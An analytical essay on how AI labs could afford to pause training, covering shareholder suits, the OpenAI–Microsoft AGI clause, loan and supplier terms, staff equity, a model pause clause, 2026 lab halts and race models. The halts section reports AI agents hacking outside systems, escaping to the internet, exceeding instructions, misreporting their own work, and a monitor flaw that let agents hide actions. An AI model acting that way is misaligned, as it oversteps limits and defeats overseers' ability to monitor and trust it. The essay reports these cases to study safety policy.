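Shareholders in an unlisted company need 2% of its shares to sue over how directors balance profit against the public benefit. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking in its latest round, 2% would be worth $25 billion, so only a few very large investors could sue. Once a company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough, which is about 24,100 Anthropic shares at the offer price.

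The minimum shareholding applies only to suits about balancing, not to suits that accuse a director of self-dealing. For example, if a director who owned shares in a rival lab voted for a pause, a shareholder with far less than the minimum could challenge the vote.

Directors are unlikely to have to pay damages over a balancing decision. Delaware lets a company's charter protect them from paying for honest mistakes. Unless the charter says otherwise, a failure to balance interests properly does not count as disloyalty or bad faith if the director had no conflict of interest. A judge could still order the board to reverse a decision, but this seems unlikely if the decision followed a documented safety problem.

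A lab may still want its investors to promise not to sue. Delaware's Supreme Court enforced a similar promise in *Manti v. Authentix* in 2021. Some minority shareholders had agreed to give up appraisal, the right to ask a court to set a fair price for their shares after a merger, but later sought it anyway. In ruling against them, the court stressed that they were experienced investors who had lawyers and had bargained over the terms.

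*New Enterprise Associates v. Rich* (2023) went further because it concerned directors' duties. Investors in the start-up Fugue had promised not to sue over certain sales of the company. A lower Delaware court held that such promises can be valid if they cover a specific kind of transaction and are reasonable in the circumstances, but that they can't protect people who deliberately harm the company or its shareholders. The judge therefore let the suit continue.

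A court would therefore probably refuse to enforce a promise never to sue a lab's directors. It would be much more likely to enforce a promise not to sue them for stopping training for up to two years after a written safety finding, but it might still see an open-ended pause as very different from the sale of a company.

People who buy shares on a stock exchange don't sign these waivers, so they aren't bound by them. The waivers work best for a private lab with a few large investors, and a lab that goes public will lose much of their protection.

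Delaware has also changed its rules on what a company can promise its shareholders. In February 2024 a judge struck down an agreement that required the investment bank Moelis to get its founder's approval for many board decisions. The legislature responded with a law, in force since August 2024, that lets companies make such agreements with current or future shareholders. The state's Supreme Court later reversed the Moelis ruling because the challenge had come too late.

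A trust with a single share counts as a shareholder under the law, so a lab could help itself hold back by agreeing not to resume training without the trust's consent. An investor could also ask the lab to promise not to pause without the investor's consent. Neither agreement can override the charter, and directors who sign or carry out either one still owe their usual duties. If a nonprofit or trust controls the lab, any such agreement should require its approval.

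### The AGI clause

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once let the lab withhold its most powerful technology from its biggest investor. When Microsoft invested in 2019, its rights covered only systems from before AGI, and OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the lab had reached AGI. The board could then have kept the new system off the market without breaking the agreement.

OpenAI's definition of AGI, a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, was a problem because it leaves plenty of room for argument. OpenAI would gain by declaring AGI early and Microsoft by denying it. In 2023 the companies reportedly added a second test, which required Microsoft to agree that the technology could earn about $100 billion in profit.

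By 2025 Microsoft wanted to remove the AGI clause from its contract with OpenAI, and OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure. Their October 2025 agreement required a panel of independent experts to verify any claim to have reached AGI. It also gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including models built after AGI. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue would still end once the panel confirmed AGI.

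The companies removed that last link in April 2026. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, the payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. As part of the simpler deal, Microsoft gave up its exclusive licence and OpenAI gained the right to sell through any cloud company.

OpenAI had a strong clause when AGI seemed remote, but traded it away in stages as the technology improved and the company needed other things from Microsoft. An investor may accept a limit that seems unlikely to matter and then work hard to remove it later. A clause that depends on what the lab does, such as stopping training, would be easier to apply than one that depends on how capable a model is.

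The revenue share OpenAI still owes is a fairly good kind of debt for a lab that pauses, because the payments fall with sales. If the rate is 20%, as press reports have put it, OpenAI owes $10 billion a year on sales of $50 billion and $5 billion if sales halve. Microsoft's licence could be more of a problem, because if OpenAI kept a dangerous model internal, it would need to be sure the licence didn't let Microsoft use or sell it.

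### What lenders can demand

A loan usually comes with covenants, which are promises about the borrower's finances, such as keeping a minimum amount of cash. If the lab breaks one, the lender can normally demand the whole loan back at once. Many contracts have a cross-default clause, under which a default on one loan counts as a default on others, so a lab could lose most of its cash within weeks of missing a single target.

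A default can also make new borrowing more expensive. Rijo reports that Broadcom's $42 billion of promised loans to Anthropic carry 9% interest, or 13% if Broadcom issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter instead of collecting cash, which would help Anthropic during a pause, when cash is short, but would leave it with a larger debt at the end. After two years, Anthropic would owe about $11.9 billion on a $10 billion loan at the lower rate and $12.9 billion at the higher one.

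Some creditors can collect a debt by withholding money they owe the lab. Zinner describes $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans that Amazon made to Anthropic. When they fall due, Amazon can choose to deduct the debt from what it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements. A lab that was counting on such payments to cover wages would have to find the money elsewhere.

According to Forkast's *anthropic spvs stack 71 billion in chip lease debt in 60 days*, Broadcom's guarantee of Anthropic's chip-lease debt covers both unpaid rent and the senior lenders' losses if the chips resell for too little. If several labs paused together, many used chips would come up for sale at once and their price would probably collapse. Broadcom would therefore have particular reason to dislike a coordinated pause.

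In 2020, when cruise ships could not sail, lenders let several cruise companies skip covenant tests for a year or more, usually in return for limits on dividends and a minimum cash balance. Lenders might be less sympathetic to a lab that chose to stop, so the lab should negotiate the same relief when it takes out the loan.

A lab should also not pledge its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, as collateral. Otherwise a default during a pause could give a dangerous model to a creditor whose main interest is to sell it. Even if the weights are not collateral, a bankruptcy court would be under pressure to sell valuable assets to pay creditors, so the safest course is to stay well away from bankruptcy.

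### What suppliers could agree to

A supplier with a guaranteed minimum payment, such as Google or Amazon in their contracts with Anthropic, can often collect it without showing that it tried to find another customer, because US courts tend to treat the minimum as payment for keeping capacity available. The usual exception for events beyond a company's control wouldn't help a lab that had chosen to pause. It might help if a government ordered the pause, but many contracts don't let the exception excuse payments.

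Buyers of liquefied natural gas sign similar contracts, often for 20 years, but with some flexibility. Many can cut a year's order by up to about 10%. If they pay for gas they don't take, they can often collect it in a later year. A lab with the same right could pay for idle chips during a pause and use the same amount of computing time later at no extra charge. This would make a pause cheaper in the long run, but it would not reduce the lab's bills during the pause.

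To lower those bills, the lab needs a right to suspend capacity at a reduced price. Suppose it owes $500 million a month for computing and can suspend half of that capacity by paying 40% of the normal price for it. Doing so would cut the monthly bill to $350 million and save $1.8 billion over a year. The supplier can rent the suspended chips to someone else, so it may lose very little if demand is strong.

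With a right to resell, the lab would have to find another customer for the chips itself. The contract should let the lab choose its buyers, so that it does not have to sell to a rival. Hospitals and universities would be safer customers, but they could not take billions of dollars' worth of chips.

A lab can also negotiate the right to cancel if delivery is late, which Anthropic already has in its Microsoft contract. Sean notes that Microsoft told investors in October that some of the chips it rents were running late. A lab could ask for a broader right to cancel any capacity the supplier hadn't started building.

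Either party can end Anthropic's contracts with SpaceXAI on 90 days' notice. A lab that relied on such a supplier during a pause might therefore lose the chips it used to serve customers. A better contract would let only the lab leave at short notice.

Suppliers more often use their terms to encourage larger orders. *What the Next Billion Costs* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) examines a deal in which the cloud company Akamai gave Anthropic the right to buy Akamai shares at $111.33 each. Anthropic earns the right to buy about 1.5 million more shares for each additional $3 billion it commits to spend, up to $9 billion, and Akamai can take shares back if Anthropic doesn't pay. If Akamai's share price rose by $50, the right earned with each $3 billion commitment would be worth about $77 million, equivalent to a 2.6% discount. This small discount rewards Anthropic for taking on bills that would make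 a pause harder.

A lab can also ask its customers for firmer promises. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been offering businesses lower prices if they sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments they can't cancel. These contracts would bring in money during a pause even if customers began to prefer a rival's model. But if the lab had to give customers a right to newer models in return, it would be less free to pause.

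Outsiders can see only some of these terms. Anthropic published many of its financing contracts when it filed to go public, but Rijo found that it had redacted the revenue targets that Google's funding depends on and the capacity targets that Amazon's depends on. Without these targets, investors can't work out how soon a pause would cut off this funding.

### Paying staff in shares

Employees of AI labs usually earn the shares in their pay over about four years. This encourages them to stay but also gives them a direct interest in the lab's growth. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes "IPO hopefuls" alongside effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can. A pause would test how many of Anthropic's staff care more about the mission than the share price.

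Suppose an employee earns 3,000 Anthropic shares a year, worth $249,000 at the offer price. If a pause halves the share price, the same shares are worth $124,500. Anthropic could make up the difference with more shares. Doing this for the whole company would take about 53 million extra shares a year at its recent rate of share-based pay, which would dilute other shareholders only slightly, by roughly 0.3%.

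Shares that staff already own are a much bigger problem. An employee with $5 million in shares would lose $2.5 million if their value halved, and compensating everyone for such losses would be very expensive. A lab can reduce the problem by encouraging staff to sell some of their shares regularly, so that less of their savings depends on the lab.

Staff at an unlisted lab can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale. In October 2025 current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion. A pause announced just before such a sale would take away money that people had planned to spend. A planned sale came under similar threat during OpenAI's 2023 staff revolt. If the company held smaller sales every three months, less money would depend on any one date. After a listing, staff often still have to wait up to six months before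 they can sell freely.

In California, a lab generally can't forbid staff to join a rival, because most such agreements are void. In Britain, Google DeepMind has reportedly paid some departing staff to stay out of the industry for up to a year. Anthropic's employee voting shares disappear if the holder joins a competitor, according to Rijo. The shares have no financial value, so the threat of losing them would give staff little reason to stay, but the rule does stop people at rival labs from voting on Anthropic's future.

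Share agreements can also silence people who want a lab to slow down. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit documents to take back shares that departing staff had already earned if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the threat after the press reported it. A lab that wants honest warnings from its researchers should promise that they will keep the shares they have earned, whatever they say.

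The most useful promise a lab can make to its staff is probably a cash retention payment for everyone who is still there after six and twelve months of a pause. It gives people time to see whether the pause will work, though those with the best offers from rivals will probably still leave.

### A pause clause in plain words

A lab could put the same basic terms into its agreements with investors, lenders and suppliers:

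1. A pause begins when the lab stops training models stronger than its strongest so far, and its chief executive, board or controlling body gives a safety reason in writing. An outside auditor checks that training has stopped. The protections below last for up to 24 months.
2. A pause is not a default or a change of business, and nobody may end a contract because of it.
3. Investors will not redeem shares, veto emergency funding or sue directors for having paused. They may still sue over fraud, self-dealing or deliberate harm.
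4. Lenders will not test the lab's cash or revenue. The lab will pay one percentage point more interest.
5. The lab may suspend half its computing for 12 months at 40% of the normal price.
6. Investors will provide an agreed amount of new money within 30 days, at a share price set by a formula.
7. No licence covers a model that the lab is holding back for safety.
8. Anyone who buys an investor's shares or a lender's loan privately must accept these terms. The controlling body must approve any change to them.

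A hypothetical lab with $12 billion in cash illustrates what the clause would do. Its bills are $700 million a month, including $500 million for computing, and its sales fall to $200 million a month as soon as it pauses. It has a $3 billion loan that requires it to keep at least $8 billion in cash. After six months without training, investors can redeem $4 billion of shares, but under the clause they would instead put in $2 billion.

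| $ billion | Without the clause | With the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Cash at the start | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| New money from investors | 0 | 2.0 |
| Shortfall over six months | −3.0 | −2.1 |
| Shares redeemed | −4.0 | 0 |
| Loan repaid early | −3.0 | 0 |
| Left after six months | 2.0 | 11.9 |
| Left after two years | Runs out after 10 months | 3.7 |

Without the clause, the redemption takes the lab's cash below $8 billion, which lets the lender demand repayment too. Suspending only the investors' right to redeem and the lender's right to demand repayment would keep the lab going for 24 months instead of 10. These are the easiest terms to ask for because they would cost investors and lenders nothing if the lab never paused.

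The right to suspend computing contracts is harder to get. A small supplier that has borrowed to build a data centre may go bankrupt on 40% of its expected income, and the lab could then lose the chips it uses to serve customers. A large cloud company could more realistically grant this right, but it needs the lab's business less.

The lab might also dispute what counts as a stronger model, much as OpenAI and Microsoft could have disputed what counts as AGI. It could keep improving an existing model in small steps and insist that it had paused. A limit on the computing power used for any training run would be easier for an auditor to check, but researchers keep finding ways to train better models with less computing power, so the limit would have to fall over time.

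The promise of new money may be the least reliable term, because investors might be unable to pay if a pause at a leading lab caused AI shares to crash. They would probably also want a yearly fee for keeping $2 billion available. A bank guarantee would reduce the risk of non-payment but add to the cost.

After two years, the lab in the example has $3.7 billion left and the protections end. If the lender then demands its $3 billion, the remaining $700 million will last about six weeks. The investors never promised to pay for a third year, so they can refuse without breaking any promise, or offer money on condition that training resumes. A new investor could also ask the lab to drop the clause, and the controlling body would find it hard to say no with so little cash left.

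## What labs did when holding back had a price

No lab is publicly known to have agreed to a full pause clause like this one. Several labs held back in 2026 anyway, usually for a few weeks.

Most of these cases involve one of the two main stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns from a very large body of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds.

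| When in 2026 | Lab | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic | Help with risky requests, in the public version of its Mythos model | No end date |
| Summer | Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models it planned to release | Two weeks, but longer for its largest run |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most advanced models | 6 to 11 days |
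| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently |
| October | Moonshot | Cyberattack material in the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro | Permanently |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

The companies themselves announced these decisions. There is no public evidence that OpenAI's Foundation or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust ordered any of them, or that investors tried to reverse any.

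### OpenAI's August halt

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped its newest models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research computing clusters. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, a new group of models, might be good enough at hacking to reach the "critical" level in its safety rules. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Dupré, 2026) reports that those rules require OpenAI to slow development at that level.

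In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release. Some of that work had restarted by then, but its largest planned run was still on hold, along with many other jobs involving Astra. That week OpenAI's safety lead, Mia Glaese, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal".

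OpenAI resumed jobs one at a time, as each met stricter rules. It isolated the riskiest jobs from the internet and built a monitoring system meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. Staff were expected to stop the job unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. Before starting the large run, OpenAI wanted smaller trial runs and more evidence that the model would behave as intended. It published no measurable standard for that evidence and did not need any outside body's agreement.

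OpenAI said that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no amount. It did estimate one lasting expense, the monitoring, which takes about 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored. Every $1 billion of monitored computing would therefore need another $200 million for monitoring.

Yicai's *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026) reports that Altman still expected to release new models soon, and that OpenAI's two-week pause in frontier model training would affect later ones. Some of the losses from the pause may therefore not have appeared yet.

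Before the halt, OpenAI's revenue had grown by 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss had risen from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Yicai reported that some shareholders were disappointed by the slow growth, but its article mentions no objection to the halt.

Sceptics quoted in the same article suspected marketing, or an excuse for training runs that had gone badly. Outsiders can't rule out either, but safety is probably the better explanation, because the attack on Hugging Face was real and OpenAI's own rules called for a slowdown.

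### A second halt and a cancelled release

In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. The company stopped training its most advanced models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

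OpenAI tested the new safeguards by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their closed environments. The agents found flaws, OpenAI fixed them, and training resumed on 1 October without internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It is unclear whether the resumed training included the large run that OpenAI had put on hold in August.

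Accounts differ on how long the pause lasted. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) gives 11 days, but the Associated Press report carried by KQED dates the decision to 25 September, six days before training resumed.

OpenAI again judged for itself when it was ready. In October two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported on a review they had done earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

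OpenAI's cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra probably had the clearest commercial cost. The company had planned to launch the model in October, in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks alone. But it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

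OpenAI's revenue stayed flat for two months, and its next release, GPT-6.2, came near the end of that period. If revenue had kept growing at the third quarter's pace, OpenAI would have collected about $1.9 billion more over those two months. The cancellation probably cost much less than that, because such fast growth was unlikely to last anyway.

Commercial caution could also explain the decision. Customers don't want an assistant that misreports its own work, and a bad launch could have damaged the product. The announcement came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when companies were under pressure to show they could control their models. Withholding a dangerous model that customers would have wanted would be much stronger evidence of a lab's restraint.

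### Anthropic's two slowdowns

Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems during tests. On 31 August the company disclosed that it had stopped its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks and suspended outside cybersecurity tests of them. Most of the reinforcement learning had resumed by then, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*.

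Anthropic said it had needed time to install live monitoring and strengthen its closed test environments. It gave up staff time, among other things, to do this. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, while product teams stopped developing new features.

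Both labs were preparing to go public at the time. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) suggests that they were competing to look the most careful without slowing so much that customers left. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told her that the halts were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

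Anthropic's second slowdown was more deliberate. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical staff also moved from advancing the models to work that included alignment. Amodei said he could extend the delay if progress by January wasn't good enough (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

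*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The pause was a modest expense, though. At its early 2026 rate, Anthropic would spend about $2.2 billion on research computing in six weeks, but the delayed run would have used only part of that, and the chips could do other work in the meantime. Anthropic also kept selling its existing models.

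Amodei announced the decision 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading and said only that it was recent. The date of the decision could matter under the disclosure rules for share offerings, though a six-week delay to one run might be too minor for those rules to cover.

The delay also had a political purpose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law to regulate the most advanced AI and presented Anthropic's voluntary steps as showing that the company believed in the law's principles. The delay was still real, but a lab can make that kind of gesture without being able to afford a long pause.

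Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the record is mixed, because Anthropic sometimes makes a short-term sacrifice to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and at other times outsiders force its decision.

### Selling a less dangerous model

A lab can also keep its release date but restrict what the model can do. Anthropic limited Mythos to selected organisations. On 9 June it released a public version, Claude Fable 5, which blocks high-risk requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. The Next Web reports that Fable 5 still topped every major benchmark. Anthropic gave up whatever customers would have paid for the blocked uses but could sell everything else, so this restraint probably cost it little.

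Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 after only three days on sale because the US government had blocked foreigners from using the company's top models. Officials had tested Fable and approved it for launch just days before its release. Anthropic objected that rival models had the same abilities, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). The halt shows that a government can interrupt a lab's sales almost overnight, whoever controls the board, but it isn't evidence of restraint because Anthropic didn't choose it.

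The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot, a Chinese lab, removed cyberattack material from the model's training data to limit misuse. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%.

Moonshot publishes its models' weights, so users can run them on their own computers and remove safeguards that Moonshot adds after training. Adding knowledge the model never learned is harder. The lower score was a small sacrifice, since few ordinary customers buy a model for its skill at attacking computers. Moonshot gave safety as its reason, though it may also have wanted to reassure foreign customers and governments. There is no report that its investors objected.

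### How weeks differ from years

None of these halts lasted long enough to strain a lab's finances much. Suppose Anthropic's next model would raise the company's annual sales of $68 billion by a fifth as soon as it came out. Releasing it six weeks late would cost about $1.6 billion in sales, less than 1% of Anthropic's cash. Releasing it two years late would cost $27 billion, and probably far more, because customers would be leaving for rivals by then.

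The halts also left most of the pressures on a lab untested. Staff could expect normal work to resume within weeks, so they had little reason to leave. The labs could keep using most of their chips, so they didn't need suppliers to release them from contracts. A director who disliked a two-week halt would gain little by fighting it, since it would end before anyone could organise a vote.

Investors' behaviour is only slightly more informative. Anthropic disclosed its summer halt in August and still sold its shares in November for more than it had expected, so its investors evidently tolerated a halt of a few weeks. OpenAI had more trouble raising money that autumn, but it was also losing far more money than Anthropic, and no report attributes the trouble to the halts.

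### What labs say they won't do alone

Since dropping its promise to pause alone, Anthropic has argued for a slowdown that would bind its rivals too.

On 4 June, in a post called "When AI Builds Itself", Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the post as saying this would let society and alignment research keep up. Anthropic was mainly worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, the company wanted a way for labs to slow down together and check that the others were doing the same.

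Anthropic did not offer to stop unilaterally. It had filed confidentially to go public three days before the post, and five days after the post it released Fable 5.

In July, employees of several labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). A copy of the signatures made on 28 July (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) lists 1,134 people, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter within hours.

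The signatures suggest that many staff might support a slowdown that also applied to rivals, but they don't show how many would stay if their lab slowed down while others carried on and their shares lost value as a result.

Amodei set out Anthropic's own plan in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. **Outside evaluators inside each lab.** They would have much the same access as employees and check whether the lab was keeping its safety commitments.
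2. **Coordination between labs in democratic countries.** The labs would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help.
3. **Coordination with authoritarian governments.** The United States and its allies would seek an agreement as far as they could verify that the other side was complying.

Anthropic committed only to the first, which costs little and doesn't slow training by itself. Amodei was open about the commercial advantage of the second. He argued that if the labs slowed down together, they could do vital safety work without giving up their market position.

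A joint pause might also break US competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. According to Lawfare, the risk depends on how the labs design the pause. A government could remove this legal risk, which is partly why the labs want government involved.

Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October registration statement as also ruling out slowing down unilaterally. Yet within weeks of filing, Anthropic unilaterally delayed its next pretraining run. Both can be true if Anthropic meant only that it wouldn't slow down enough to lose its competitive position, but that would rule out any pause long enough to need a reserve.

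Amodei's November essay supports this interpretation. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because AI would bring great benefits. He did not cite lack of money as a reason. He also believes people can build AI safely, and added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He did not explain what evidence would change his mind or how Anthropic would pay its bills if it stopped.

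Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, welcomed the essay but thought it asked for far too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. He wants labs to pause research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a deal with China. If he is right, the halts of 2026 were far too short to matter much except as practice.

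### What employees and critics said in November

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, organised a public statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cited Anthropic's dropped pause commitment. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and some signers want AI to advance faster. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

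On 24 November, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had struggled in tests to control models far more powerful than their public ones. Some insiders thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep future models internal.

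OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Neither company cited money as a reason to continue, and neither promised to stop training. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, which supports Anthropic's point about internal models.

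## Testing each structure against a race

The halts of 2026 were too short for rivals to pull far ahead. Rivals might do so during a longer pause, and a lab can't prevent that with cash reserves.

### A race without money

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

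A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *e* if a rival does, where *e* stands for enmity. Everyone gets 0 in a disaster. At *e* = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. The number of teams is *n*, and the highest capability a team can have is *µ*. When *µ* is large, capability matters more than taking risks.

If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each one settles on the same level of safety:

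***s* = *µ* ÷ (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1**

With *µ* and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. If enmity in the two-team race falls to 0.5, both teams choose total safety.

The teams in this model have no investors, bills or customers. They skimp on safety only because they want to win, so better financing would not change their behavior. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar problem in a winner-takes-all race, where the fear of coming second makes waiting less attractive even though a catastrophe would hurt everyone.

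*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds arrival times to the race. Three labs compete for a commercial prize, and a lab that arrives a year before a rival multiplies its odds against that rival by about 2.5. If all three arrive together, each has a one in three chance of winning. By the same formula, a lab that arrives a year after the other two has a 17% chance. The 2.5 is an assumption about how labs race, which Gan chose so that the labs in the model would spend half their computing on research.

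### Two costs of stopping

A pause costs a lab money and lowers its chance of winning. The example below separates these two effects. The values of *q* come from applying Gan's odds to a lab that arrives three or twelve months late, and the other numbers are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | The lab's chance of winning if it carries on | 40% |
| *q* | Its chance of winning if it pauses | 35% after three months, 21% after twelve |
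| *V* | What winning is worth to whoever decides | $1,000 billion |
| *L* | What they get if a rival wins | $200 billion |
| *d* | Chance of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing, if the lab carries on | 20% |
| *d′* | Chance of that disaster if the lab pauses | 10% |
| *C* | Bills and lost income during the pause | $30 billion for three months, $120 billion for twelve |
| *F* | The part of *C* that financing covers | None or all |

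The lab gains from pausing if the first of these amounts is larger than the other two together:

- **Gain from lower risk** = (*d* − *d′*) × [*p* × *V* + (1 − *p*) × *L*]
- **Cost of falling behind** = (1 − *d′*) × (*p* − *q*) × (*V* − *L*)
- **Uncovered bills** = *C* − *F*

For a three-month delay, the gain from lower risk is 10% of $520 billion, or $52 billion. The cost of falling behind is 0.9 × 0.05 × $800 billion, or $36 billion.

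| $ billion | Three months alone | Twelve months alone | Twelve months, rivals stop too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from lower risk | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| Cost of falling behind | −36 | −137 | 0 |
| Bills and lost income | −30 | −120 | −70 |
| **Result with no financing** | **−14** | **−205** | **−18** |
| **Result with full financing** | **16** | **−85** | **52** |

Full financing changes the decision about the three-month delay, because the lab then gains $16 billion by waiting instead of losing $14 billion.

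Full financing doesn't change the lab's decision about pausing alone for twelve months. The lab would still do better by carrying on, even if the pause removed all risk of disaster. The longest delay it would accept with full financing is about four months.

If rivals stop too, the lab keeps its 40% chance of winning. Its bills shrink, to $70 billion in this example, because its customers have no better model to switch to. But it still has to pay for its chips, so the decision to stop depends on financing again. A reserve could therefore be most useful in a coordinated pause, although people usually discuss reserves as a way to stop alone.

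The example assumes that one lab's pause halves the risk for everyone, but Gan finds a smaller effect. If one of three labs cuts its research to almost nothing, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% of their computing to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, whereas a rule that held all three labs to the same low level would reduce it to 6%. Stopping alone therefore achieves about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule would. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and is at the high end of estimates, but Gan's point about relative size doesn't depend on it alone, because the faster labs keep running when others slow down.

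### Racing for the mission

*V* and *L* needn't be money. The directors of a charity might use them to measure how well things turn out for the world. If they thought a rival's victory would be worthless, *L* would be zero. In the example, the gain from a three-month delay would then be $40 billion and the cost of falling behind $45 billion, so they would refuse even a short delay that someone else paid for. Directors who care only about the mission can race harder than investors, who might also own shares in the rival.

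The best argument for racing is that a careful lab makes everyone safer by winning. Suppose a lab believes that its own AI would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster and its rivals' AI a 30% chance. If it keeps racing, it has a 40% chance of winning, and the overall risk of disaster is 22%. If it pauses alone for a year, its chance of winning drops to 21%. Even if it used that year to make its own AI perfectly safe, the overall risk would rise to almost 24%, because a careless rival would probably win.

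Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that his "Race to the Top" strategy means showing that careful practices can succeed so that other labs copy them, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He thinks the strategy works best for a lab that is ahead, though he accepts that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

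A lab at the front can also study the most capable models. Amodei thinks pausing in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too weak to show how a dangerous one might behave. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models are much more informative, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

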